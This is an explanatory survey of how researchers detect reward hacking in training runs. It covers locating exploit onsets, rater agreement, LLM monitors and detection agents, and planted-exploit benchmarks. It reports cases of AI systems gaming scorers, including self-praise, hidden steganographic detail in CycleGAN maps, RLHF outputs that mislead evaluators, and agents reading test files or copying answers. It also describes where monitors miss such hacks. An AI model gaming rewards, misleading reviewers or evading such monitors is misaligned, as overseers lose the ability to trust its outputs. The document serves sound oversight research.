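For a run of about 600 steps, a reviewer might read 30 outputs at every hundredth step, including step 0, for a total of 210. If the exploit is rare at step 100 and common at step 200, the reviewer can read outputs from step 150 next, and then from the middle of whichever half contains the rise. Four halvings narrow the onset to about six steps and require reading another 120 outputs. Reading 30 outputs at every step would mean reading about 18,000.

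However, thirty outputs give only a rough count. At a true prevalence of 20%, a sample of that size can easily contain anything from two to ten cases, so the last halvings may pick the wrong half. Once the reviewer has named a phrase, a text search can count it exactly across every saved output. Some onsets are also gradual. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, so its range in the table is wide. The coarse sweep in the second step is worth doing even when halving from the two ends looks quicker, because an exploit can rise and then disappear, as it did under Lyu and colleagues' judges.

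The procedure comes from studying how automated detectors searched these runs, and Wang and colleagues have not tested it on human reviewers. In three successful traces, the detector looked across the whole run, picked out a suspicious habit, and then narrowed the interval in which the habit could have started. It put the onsets at steps 91, 115 and 480, against reference values of 91, 116 and 478. In a fourth trace, it looked almost only at the first and last checkpoints. It recognised that the policy was overusing words like "empower", but put the onset at step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116.

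The fourth trace used a different language model, so the search strategy may not be the only reason for the poor result. But two checkpoints show only that the change happened somewhere between them, so even a reviewer who is good at recognising exploits can't use them to date the onset. Wang and colleagues say a convincing report should include outputs from before the onset in which the habit is rare or absent, a stretch in which it rises sharply, and later outputs that still earn reward for it. A team that accepted step 631 as the onset and went back to step 600 would restore a policy that had been exploiting its judge for almost 500 steps.

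## Judging what was seen: reviewers' errors, disagreement and confirmation

The weakest common way to judge rollouts is for one member of the team that trained the policy to watch the videos and decide alone. Rocamonde and colleagues judged their CLIP-trained humanoid this way. The rater, an author who had also run many of the experiments, sorted each pose's rollouts into five groups by whether the humanoid held the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the 100 steps. They call the protocol "very basic" and possibly biased, and they published videos of the trained agents so that others could judge for themselves.

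With one rater, nobody can tell how much the results depend on that rater. The rule for success is also slightly unclear. In the main text, a rollout is a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the steps, but in the appendix it must have held the pose for more than 50 steps. Every rollout in the middle group is a success under the first rule and a failure under the second. A second rater would probably have asked about this before the counting began.

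How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. A lenient or hopeful rater can hardly explain why the humanoid always knelt with the largest CLIP model and never with the smaller ones. The improvement from 91% to 100% after the team moved the camera is less secure, because it rests on nine rollouts and the protocol doesn't hide the version of the scene from the rater. The new camera position may also have made the knees easier to see, in which case some of the gain would come from a change in the ratings rather than better kneeling.

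The team's other check, a set of labelled images, has the same weakness. An author labelled those too, using the same written criteria, so a mistake in the criteria would affect both checks.

### Five raters who could not see the score

Wang and colleagues used a much better protocol to audit CHERRL, the training environment in which they planted biases in a judge. They took 120 answers from four of their runs. For each run, ten came from before the onset of the exploit, ten from around it and ten from after it. Five of the authors then labelled every answer independently on a three-level scale:

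- 0 if the planted habit was absent
- 1 if it was visible but weak or occasional
- 2 if it was a stable, dominant part of the answer.

The raters practised on separate examples, then saw the answers in random order, each with its prompt and a definition of the habit to look for. They did not see the training step, the reward, the estimated onset or each other's labels. A rater who knows that an answer comes from late in training, or that it scored suspiciously well, may find the habit because they expect it.

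All five reviewers gave the same label to 85 of the 120 answers. Four agreed on another 16, and three on the remaining 19. On 34 of the 35 answers where they disagreed, their labels were only one level apart. The other answer received both a 0 and a 2.

Wang and colleagues summarise this with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

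Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two raters of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. The result was 0.897, so the raters disagreed about a tenth as much as they would by chance.

On an ordered scale, alpha treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 0 and 1. To estimate roughly how much this raises alpha, suppose the three labels were equally common, and measure disagreement by the squared distance between them. Two random labels then differ by one level 4/9 of the time and by two levels 2/9 of the time, so $D_e = \tfrac{4}{9}\times 1 + \tfrac{2}{9}\times 4 \approx 1.33$. The raters' labels differed in 14.9% of paired comparisons, almost always by one level, so $D_o$ is about 0.15 and alpha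 about 0.89. If every disagreement counted the same, alpha would be only about 0.78. Raters who need to know whether a habit exists can tolerate some confusion between "weak" and "dominant". Confusion between "absent" and "weak" is more of a problem for dating an onset, and it occurred in at least 16 of the 120 answers.

### Agreeing on an exploit and discovering one

The audit is good evidence that people can recognise these habits consistently, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have discovered them. Unlike someone inspecting a real run, the raters had a definition to work from, had practised on examples and had co-written a paper about planted biases.

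The choice of runs probably made the task easier too. The exploits in the four audited runs were self-praise (twice), certain overused words and a three-part format. Wang and colleagues left out the two health runs in which the exploit was a polite or reassuring closing, which is much harder to tell from ordinary politeness.

The automated detectors give some idea of what happens without a definition. Two simple language-model monitors checked three answers from each of 16 training steps for evidence of reward hacking, and neither raised an alarm in any of the three health runs. People might do better, but a fair test would have to show them the answers without telling them what to look for.

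Agreement can also be much lower when the category calls for more interpretation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which people and language models tried to persuade someone to choose a wrong answer. Judges then labelled the persuaders' statements. The judges agreed least on "misleading", meaning technically true but likely to steer the listener wrong, with an alpha of 0.44. A reviewer who asks colleagues whether an answer "seems misleading" will probably get agreement closer to 0.44 than to 0.897.

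High agreement doesn't make a verdict correct either. Raters who share a blind spot, like the people who watched the robot claw from a single camera, can have a high alpha and all be wrong.

### Detail hidden below the threshold of sight

Sometimes the evidence is in the image but no human eye can find it. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a system that learns to turn one kind of picture into another without matched examples. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turned a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, turned a map $y$ back into a photograph. Part of the training objective was to make the round trip as accurate as possible, by reducing

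$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x\rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y\rVert$$

Other networks checked that the maps looked like real maps and the photographs like real photographs. This setup was meant to make $F$ preserve the content of the scene, such as where the buildings and roads were.

The maps looked right, and the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even in details the maps did not appear to contain. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots, and the dots reappeared in the reconstruction although the map showed that area as plain grey. A vast number of photographs, with different roof colours and trees in different places, would fit the same map, so $G$ could not have reconstructed the dots from anything visible in it.

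Chu and colleagues enlarged the areas that looked plain, amplified their local contrast, and found a fine pattern that was absent from a real map treated the same way. To test whether $G$ relied on this pattern, they added random noise to the map. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, far too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any larger amount did. Saving the map as an ordinary compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied slowly across the picture had little effect. So most of the information was in faint, fine-grained variation and not in the map that people see.

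Reviewers could not have found this by looking at the maps, however carefully. But they can notice when a result is better than anything visible explains, and then test it with a change that should not affect it, such as lightly compressing a generated image. If the image keeps its high score, the score probably does not depend on a pattern this fragile. If the score collapses, something invisible was contributing to it, although the scorer may simply be oversensitive to compression.

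### Outputs that persuade people

Text can mislead a reviewer without hiding anything. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a policy on a reward model that imitates people's judgements. The policy was tested on two tasks where the correct answer was known. In one, it answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a short program.

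For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the task's two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

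They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, who judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For each task there were 250 questions. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten, during which they could run the program. The results were striking:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
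|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540), so the evaluators did not become careless. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes after the model was trained.

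The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. The trained model invented evidence, such as economic statistics, that readers found convincing. Before training, its invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and its argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure, so the programmers evaluating them relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The version from before training passed 58.3%, but the evaluators could more easily see that it was wrong.

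Wen and colleagues conclude that checking a few examples may not be enough, because developers can be misled like other people. This would be a serious problem for human inspection, but later work casts doubt on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the original code and experiments and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. After correcting these for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

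The percentages in the table, including the 24-point increase in approved errors, are therefore poor evidence about the normal effect of RLHF. They may still be useful evidence about how people judge outputs, because the evaluators did give those verdicts, and a team whose training has gone wrong could face similar outputs.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a benchmark set in a marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements). This fits the idea that responses can win approval without being honest, but the study did not measure whether careful reviewers become worse at finding errors.

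*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found nearly the opposite, that the policy's fabrications became easier to identify as training to persuade went on. The judges were saved checkpoints of the model, not people, so this is weak evidence about human reviewers, but it shows that optimisation need not make falsehoods subtler. Later checkpoints were also worse at recognising fabrications from any given stage of training, which is a good reason not to ask a trained policy to review its own work.

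A team can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing its reviewers on outputs from before and after training whose correctness it already knows, and measuring what share of the incorrect ones they approve. If that share rises after training, fewer complaints from reviewers don't show that the outputs have improved.

### When strange behaviour is legitimate

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and take a merely unfamiliar solution for reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues collected several cases in which experts found good behaviour bizarre. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Players learn as children to make this move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver of DeepMind recalls that players thought the person placing the stones might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game,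 and the idea is now part of normal Go knowledge.

The poker program Libratus did something similar in 2017 by occasionally betting everything it had into a pot of 100 or 200 dollars. Strong players had avoided such bets partly because bad players make them for no reason. Libratus beat top players while playing this way, and such bets have since become much more popular among professionals.

In both games, the result showed whether the odd behaviour was legitimate, because winning was the real goal and nobody could fake a win. When a policy trains on a model's score, a high score can't show this, because an exploit would score highly too.

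Sometimes the reviewer is wrong about what is possible. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for new experiments with entangled photons, whose properties are linked even when they are apart. Krenn gave it two sources of photon pairs, each able to produce three linked states, and assumed that the result could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found a solution with ten. This looks like a bug in the simulator, and a hurried reviewer might have added a rule to exclude it. Krenn instead spent several days discussing it with Anton Zeilinger, who supervised the project. They found that the assumed limit was wrong. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, in which it is impossible to tell which source the photons came from.

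A case from nuclear fusion is harder to classify. A policy learned to control a reactor's magnetic coils to keep the hot plasma inside stable. It did keep the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists feared it would break. They asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the policy's control and retrained it. The new policy succeeded without the strain. Whether the first policy was hacking its reward depends on whether avoiding damage to the reactor was part of the task. Every engineer would have agreed that it was, but the reward didn't include it.

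False alarms also distort counts, especially of rare exploits. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts. In 1,000 rollouts with a prevalence of 1%, the reviewer flags nine of the ten exploits and about 50 honest rollouts, so about 85% of the flags are wrong. If $q$ is the share of rollouts flagged, $r$ the share of exploits recognised and $f$ the share of honest rollouts wrongly flagged, an estimate of the true prevalence is

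$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%, the true rate. But if the team believes that $f$ is 4% when it is really 5%, the estimate more than doubles. For rare exploits, confirming each flagged case is therefore better than relying on the correction.

### From suspicion to finding

Before watching, the reviewer should write down the intended behaviour, the near misses that do not count, and anything the policy must not do on the way. Rocamonde and colleagues wrote down the intended behaviour for every pose and the near misses for some. The fusion case shows the value of listing what the policy must not do, which is easy to forget because it seems too obvious to mention. Written criteria also keep reviewers from rejecting a solution just because it is unfamiliar. If the instruction was to close a drawer and the robot does it neatly with its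 elbow, the reviewer can check the list and see that nothing rules this out.

A suspicious rollout needs a second view, or a measurement that the policy was not trained to satisfy. The students who trained the FetchReach arm used the simulator's coordinates for this. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from 2002, when Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. The circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, showed that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. These signals were stable enough to look right during the two milliseconds that the scoring program measured, so a second reading from that program would have given the same wrong answer.

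Next, the team counts how common the behaviour is before and after training. One strange rollout may be an accident, and training did not teach a behaviour that was equally common at the start. Luo and colleagues made this comparison for the wrong-drawer behaviour. If people do the counting, the team should mix rollouts from early and late checkpoints and hide the training steps and scores from them, as in the CHERRL audit. At least two people should label the same rollouts so the team can see how often they disagree.

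Finally, the team closes the suspected loophole and retrains. When the developer of the Pokémon agent raised the threshold for a new screen, the agent left the flowers and explored the rest of the map, which is strong evidence that the animations had been holding it there. As a related control, Klissarov and colleagues stopped counting the NetHack agent's successes during hallucinations. Pourcel and colleagues, another team in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, had a language model write programming puzzles and a second model label the skills each puzzle needed. The first model began to add comments listing skills that the code did not involve, and the second copied those skills into its labels. The team then showed the second model only the code, without the comments.

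If the behaviour disappears after the team closes the suspected loophole, and an independent measure improves, the team has good evidence for its explanation. If the behaviour stays, the loophole was probably not the cause, or the team did not fully close it. In either case, somebody has to look at the new rollouts. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders first learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever, because the playing area had no edge. After the team added boundaries, the hiders learned to push ramps through them, and the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

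## What inspection costs, and what models can take over

The hide-and-seek team had to watch new videos after every fix. To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in 1% of rollouts, a reviewer must watch 299 random rollouts. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 2.5 hours. Repeating it at 50 checkpoints takes about 125 hours, or three working weeks.

### How the hours multiply

More generally, the time needed is

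$$\text{hours} = \frac{n \, c \, k \, m \, t}{3600}$$

for $n$ clips at each of $c$ checkpoints on each of $k$ tasks, with $m$ reviewers and $t$ seconds per clip. With $n$ at 299, small changes to the plan become expensive:

| Plan | Hours |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint, 30-second clips | 2.5 |
| 50 checkpoints | 125 |
| 50 checkpoints, two reviewers | 249 |
| 50 checkpoints, five-minute clips | 1,246 |
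| 50 checkpoints, 30-second clips, 40 tasks | 4,983 |

The last plan would take one person about two and a half years, but few teams need it. Watching 299 clips of every task makes sense only if the team wants to make a separate claim about each one. To estimate the overall prevalence, it can watch 299 clips in total, spread across all the tasks.

Watching fewer clips per checkpoint also saves a lot of time. Watching 30 clips at each of 50 checkpoints takes 12.5 hours. The 30 clips from any one checkpoint give a 96% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in 10% of its rollouts. All 1,500 clips give a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that stays at 0.2% of rollouts throughout. This plan mainly misses exploits that are both rare and short-lived.

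Long rollouts are harder to review quickly. Fast playback can hide a failed grasp, and text needs careful reading. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers spent three minutes on each answer and programmers spent about nine minutes on each program, yet they still approved many wrong answers and programs. At that pace, reviewing 299 answers takes about 15 hours, and reviewing 299 programs takes about 45.

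Agent records can take much longer to read. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* reports that a long office task can involve dozens or hundreds of calls to the model. If each record takes an hour to read, 299 of them take more than seven working weeks.

Training runs can also be very large. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes one that produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or about 41 per second. The size of a run hardly affects the sample needed to estimate prevalence, since 299 random rollouts are as informative about 100 million as about 100,000. But in a run of 100 million, an exploit with a prevalence of one in 100,000 still occurs about 1,000 times, and training may reward it each time. A reviewer would need about 300,000 random rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it, which is too many for people to review.

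### Labelling a fixed set of states once

People can avoid repeating some of the work. Rocamonde and colleagues wanted to compare many versions of their CLIP scorer, varying the model's size and the strength of a correction that removes irrelevant parts of the image's vector. The correction uses a second sentence, "a humanoid robot", to describe the neutral state, and emphasises the direction from that sentence to the task sentence. To judge every version by its results, they would have had to train a policy with each one and have someone watch 100 rollouts of each policy. With four model sizes and five strengths, for example, that would be 2,000 rollouts for a single pose.

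Instead, they labelled one set of pictures for each pose, marking whether the humanoid was in the pose. They then measured how far each scorer was from the labels, using the EPIC distance, a way to compare two reward functions without training a policy. It ignores differences that do not affect which policy is best, such as doubling every score. When the reward depends only on the state, the distance is

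$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and the labels. The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none, and 1 if the scores are exactly the wrong way round. Rocamonde and colleagues found that it tracked the success of the trained policies well.

*RoboReward* gives further evidence that such tests are informative. In simulation, the team trained policies on three robot tasks with reward models of varying accuracy. The models' accuracy on a fixed set of held-out attempts correlated at 0.83 with the success of the resulting policies.

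Training can take the policy to states that a fixed set of labelled pictures doesn't cover. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to each of 50 kneeling pictures and 0 to each of 50 others, so its distance from the labels is 0. The distance stays at 0 even if the scorer would also give 1 to an odd crouch that is not in the set. Adding a picture of the crouch, labelled 0, raises the distance only to 0.10, because the crouch is just one picture in 101. But training reinforces the crouch for as long as it scores well, so a policy that finds it can end up crouching in every rollout.

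The team can reduce this problem by labelling some new pictures from each later checkpoint, especially high-scoring ones, and checking whether the scorer's output still matches the human labels. Labelling 30 pictures from each of 50 checkpoints takes about two hours at five seconds per picture. A still picture is enough to judge a pose, but people need a clip to spot a failed grasp or a generated video that barely moves.

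### Models as viewers of robot videos

A model could also watch the videos first and pass on only the suspicious ones. *Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4V, a vision-language model now mainly of historical interest. The researchers collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks, most of them filmed with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper, and made 114 test cases from them. Each test case included a video in which the task succeeded but was done badly, such as handing a person scissors points first, and another in which it was done well. GPT-4V received up to 30 frames from a video and had to list any undesirable behaviour.

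The model found 69% of the faults that people had listed, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. Most of its errors were references to things that had not happened in the video, with 116 such cases among 262 criticisms. It criticized 93% of the bad videos and 94% of the good ones, so the presence of criticism did not help distinguish them.

GPT-4V had more trouble seeing what happened in a video than judging whether it was acceptable. When GPT-4 read human-written descriptions of the events in each bad video, it found the fault in 110 of 114 cases, though this test was easier because the writers had already picked out the important events. In another test, people told GPT-4V which of the events in its criticisms had not occurred. Its precision rose to 98%, and it criticised only about 2% of the good videos, but the share of faults it found fell to 63% because it tended to delete partly wrong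 criticisms instead of correcting them.

In that test, someone still had to check the video, although "did the gripper touch the plate?" is quicker to answer than "is anything wrong here?". Guan and colleagues suggest that depth cameras, sound or the robot's own sensors could be used to answer many such specific questions.

GPT-4V did better with pairs, preferring the good video to the bad one 96% of the time. But when both videos were good or both were bad, it always reported a difference that wasn't there. A team that asks a model to compare early and late checkpoints should therefore include some pairs from the same checkpoint, to measure how often the model reports a change when there is none.

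#### Newer models

For a newer picture, the *RoboReward* team asked 22 models to rate 2,831 robot attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). People had verified the correct rating for each attempt. The table shows how far some of the models were from it on average. The last column covers 1,000 attempts by real policies, with natural failures:

| Model | Average error, all footage | Average error, real policy attempts |
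|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 | 1.44 |

The last column is the better guide for a reviewer, because the failures in the other column are successful videos that the team paired with a different instruction or cut off early. Neither column includes policies that had learned to exploit a scorer, so errors on real exploits could be larger.

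The averages also hide large differences between robots and camera views. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one collection of videos and 1.37 on another, and Gemini 3 Pro's ranged at least from 0.37 to 1.49. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But because error can vary this much, a team should test any model on a few dozen labelled videos from its own robot before relying on it.

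The same project compared models with a person as the source of reward for a real robot arm. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials after training:

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the gap between the person and RoboReward 8B could be partly chance, but the gap between the person and Gemini is too large for that. Judging the attempts also took the person fairly little time. Training lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt took at most 70, so there were at least 86 attempts per task. At a minute each, a person can judge 86 attempts in about an hour and a half. In a run that small, it's hard to justify using a model that does worse.

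### Models that read a whole training run

Text is easier for models to inspect, and the strongest evidence comes from CHERRL, the environment with planted biases. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model that can open the outputs from any training step, search them, run its own statistics and keep a list of hypotheses. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not to how much of each score came from the planted bias. They compared it with the simple monitor that looked at a few answers from one training step at a time and raised no alarm in the health runs.

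| Task and planted feature | Reference onset | Best detection agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, friendly tone | 68 | 75 | no alarm |
| Health, certain phrases | 91 | 86 | no alarm |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | no alarm |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

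The best agent found all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the three-part format, whose onset was gradual. Giving the monitor the scores as well did not help it find the three exploits it had missed. The monitor never compared a friendly closing line with the answers from before training.

The agent cost about $0.05 per run and the monitor about $0.003, averaged over four of the six runs. Both prices are trivial next to human labour. The monitor used about 100,000 tokens per run, including its own instructions and verdicts, which would take a person about five hours to read. The monitor's lower price is therefore little reason to choose it. Its estimates of the same onset also varied more when the team repeated the test, typically by more than 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the agent.

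The agent is cheap to run in large part because its model, Qwen3.5-plus, is cheap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used fewer tokens when running an Opus model but cost $1.56 per run. It also found all six exploits, but with larger errors. The Qwen agent did worse when its search was restricted. When it could look at the data only a few times, it often placed the onset near the end of the run, after the exploit had become obvious.

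A detector can correctly flag reward hacking but misidentify its cause. In the friendly-tone run, the best agent attributed the hacking to the answers' comments about themselves, and another version attributed it to wordiness. On the health questions, Claude Code with a Haiku model placed the onset of self-praise 302 steps too early and attributed the hacking to growing answer length. Penalising long answers would probably have left the self-praise in place. Someone therefore has to read the outputs that a detector cites, but this takes minutes instead of hours.

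False alarms are a bigger unknown because all six runs contained an exploit. Wang and colleagues also had two runs in which the policy never learned the planted feature, which would have been natural controls. Without such a test, a team can't tell how seriously to take an alarm about its own run.

### Sending the flags to people

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, combined models and people. In this benchmark, which first appeared in November 2025, coding agents attempted 154 hard programming problems and could read or edit the files that tested their programs. Three kinds of automatic check then looked for cheating:

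- hidden tests that the agent had never seen
- a program that noticed changes to the test files
- language-model judges that read the final code.

In the full version of the procedure, a person reviewed a case if any of five judges or either of the other checks flagged it. People reviewed 27 problems this way, instead of reading all 462 solutions from three agents.

The judges were the most useful check. Across 308 solutions by two of the agents, Gabor and colleagues confirmed 12 cases of reward hacking. The GPT-5 judge missed two of these and wrongly flagged three other solutions. The hidden tests were less reliable. They flagged some legitimate programs that were too slow or failed on an unusual input, and they passed three of Claude Code's shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed the visible tests, so a team that reviews only successful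 rollouts would miss them.

These error rates allow a rough estimate of the labour saved. If 10,000 rollouts included 100 hacks, a judge with GPT-5's error rates would flag about 83 of the hacks and 99 honest rollouts, so a person would have to read about 182. Gabor and colleagues also cite an evaluation on more complex tasks by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the judge missed the same share of hacks but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest rollouts. At that rate, the person would read about 540 rollouts, which is still about 95% fewer than all 10,000.

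In both cases, 17 hacks get through. They make up less than 0.2% of the unflagged rollouts, so a person would have to read about 1,700 of those at random for a 95% chance of finding one. Gabor and colleagues spot-checked some unflagged solutions but considered a full review infeasible. They think it unlikely that many illegitimate solutions got past all the checks, but a small spot check can't establish this. If someone read 100 of the roughly 435 unflagged solutions and found no hacks, up to about 3% of all the unflagged solutions could still be hacks. That would be about 13, more than the 12 that the checks found. GPT-5's miss rate is also a minimum, because it leaves out any hacks that every check missed.

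The audit of the office agent Occamy-1.0, in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, adds a stage after the automatic detectors and the reading of each trajectory in context. The team checks the most serious verdicts against the raw record of tool calls and the evidence the grader used. If evidence is missing, the case stays "unknown" and goes to a person. This rule is sensible because forcing a choice between "hack" and "honest" would probably clear many cases that nobody could check.

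The raw record matters because some cheating is invisible in the final answer. During training, agents found reference answers on public websites such as Hugging Face. A copied answer looks excellent, but the log of pages the agent opened shows where it came from.

The team also uses confirmed cases to improve its automatic detectors, so the next audit is better at finding similar tricks. Somebody at the second stage still has to spot new kinds of tricks, so it is worth giving people some random trajectories that passed every check.

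### Planting exploits where a program can see them

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, argue that researchers should rely much less on this kind of review, because inspection by human experts does not scale and language-model judges can be unreliable and expensive. They propose planting exploits in the environment so that a program can detect every use of them.

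They did this with text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word. The agent also gets a small file system in which one file contains the solution. If the agent opens that file, the program records a hack. In other games they planted a bug, such as one that lets the player put a larger disk on top of a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi.

Because counting is automatic, the team could test many conditions. Most models hacked more when the game was harder. An explicit ban reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. In sessions of ten Wordle games with a shared memory, an agent that had hacked once almost always hacked again, so a reviewer who finds one hack in a long session should read the rest of it.

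Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic computer tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and had the system log every access. They recorded 2,225 attempts for about $2,500, a little over a dollar each. Paying people to read that many transcripts would have cost far more.

Somebody has to imagine an exploit before planting it, and nobody on the StarCraft team would have planted the one that their agents found. Roth and colleagues accept this limitation. They call their benchmark "sound but not complete", meaning that every flag corresponds to a real access, but the system records an agent that cheats in some other way as honest. Their rates are therefore lower bounds.

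How often a model uses one planted exploit is also a poor guide to how often it will use another. In the text games, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of sessions. On the computer tasks, GLM-5.2 hacked more often than three other models, but it hacked least often of the four on a benchmark where the tests contradict the instructions. On EvilGenie, none of the four hacked more than 2% of the time.

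A log of file accesses can't show what the agent did with the information. After one task, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The log would look the same if the model had copied the solution and not mentioned it, but anyone who reads the model's final report can see the difference.

Planted files cover only part of the risk for a policy trained on an image scorer or a judge. They test whether the policy takes a shortcut in its environment, but a typographic attack or a self-praising answer exploits the scorer itself. The closest equivalent for scorer exploits is a planted bias like those in CHERRL, and as with planted files, someone has to think of it first.

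The experiments suggest that reading only the start of each transcript can save time. Even when Roth and colleagues had warned the agents in general terms not to hack, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the attempt. If that holds elsewhere, the first quarters of four equally long transcripts contain about twice as many first hacks as one whole transcript, for the same amount of reading. It may not hold for exploits that an agent tries only after honest attempts have failed, unlike a folder of solutions, which the agent can find from the start.

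### When the reader shares the scorer's blind spots

A model that reads the rollouts may be fooled by the same things as the scorer. CHERRL is a weak test of this. Its judges and its best detector both come from the Qwen3.5 family, but the judges' biases came from an added instruction rather than their own weaknesses. The detector's success therefore doesn't show whether it would detect a fault that Qwen models naturally miss.

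Using another company's model to read the outputs helps only if it has different weaknesses. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, judge models from several companies accepted replies that contained no answer.

Readers can also miss the same cases because they all lack the same information. Gabor and colleagues tried seven models as judges, and each missed at least two cases on problems with faulty or overly strict tests. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judges saw the problem and the final program but not the tests, so a program written to pass the incorrect test may have looked like an honest mistake. Adding more judges with the same input would not have fixed this. It is better to give the reader something the scorer did not have, such as a second camera view, the test file, or the original model's answer to the same question.

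A team can also measure how many exploits its readers miss by mixing known exploits into the rollouts they check. The most useful are those that the scorer rated highly. If a model recognises 35 out of 50, its recognition rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. People can then read the same batch without seeing the model's verdicts. If they catch most of the 15 that the model missed, it is worth having them read rollouts that the model has passed. If they miss the same 15, the team needs a different kind of evidence, because more reading won't reveal those exploits, even at a lower price per token.
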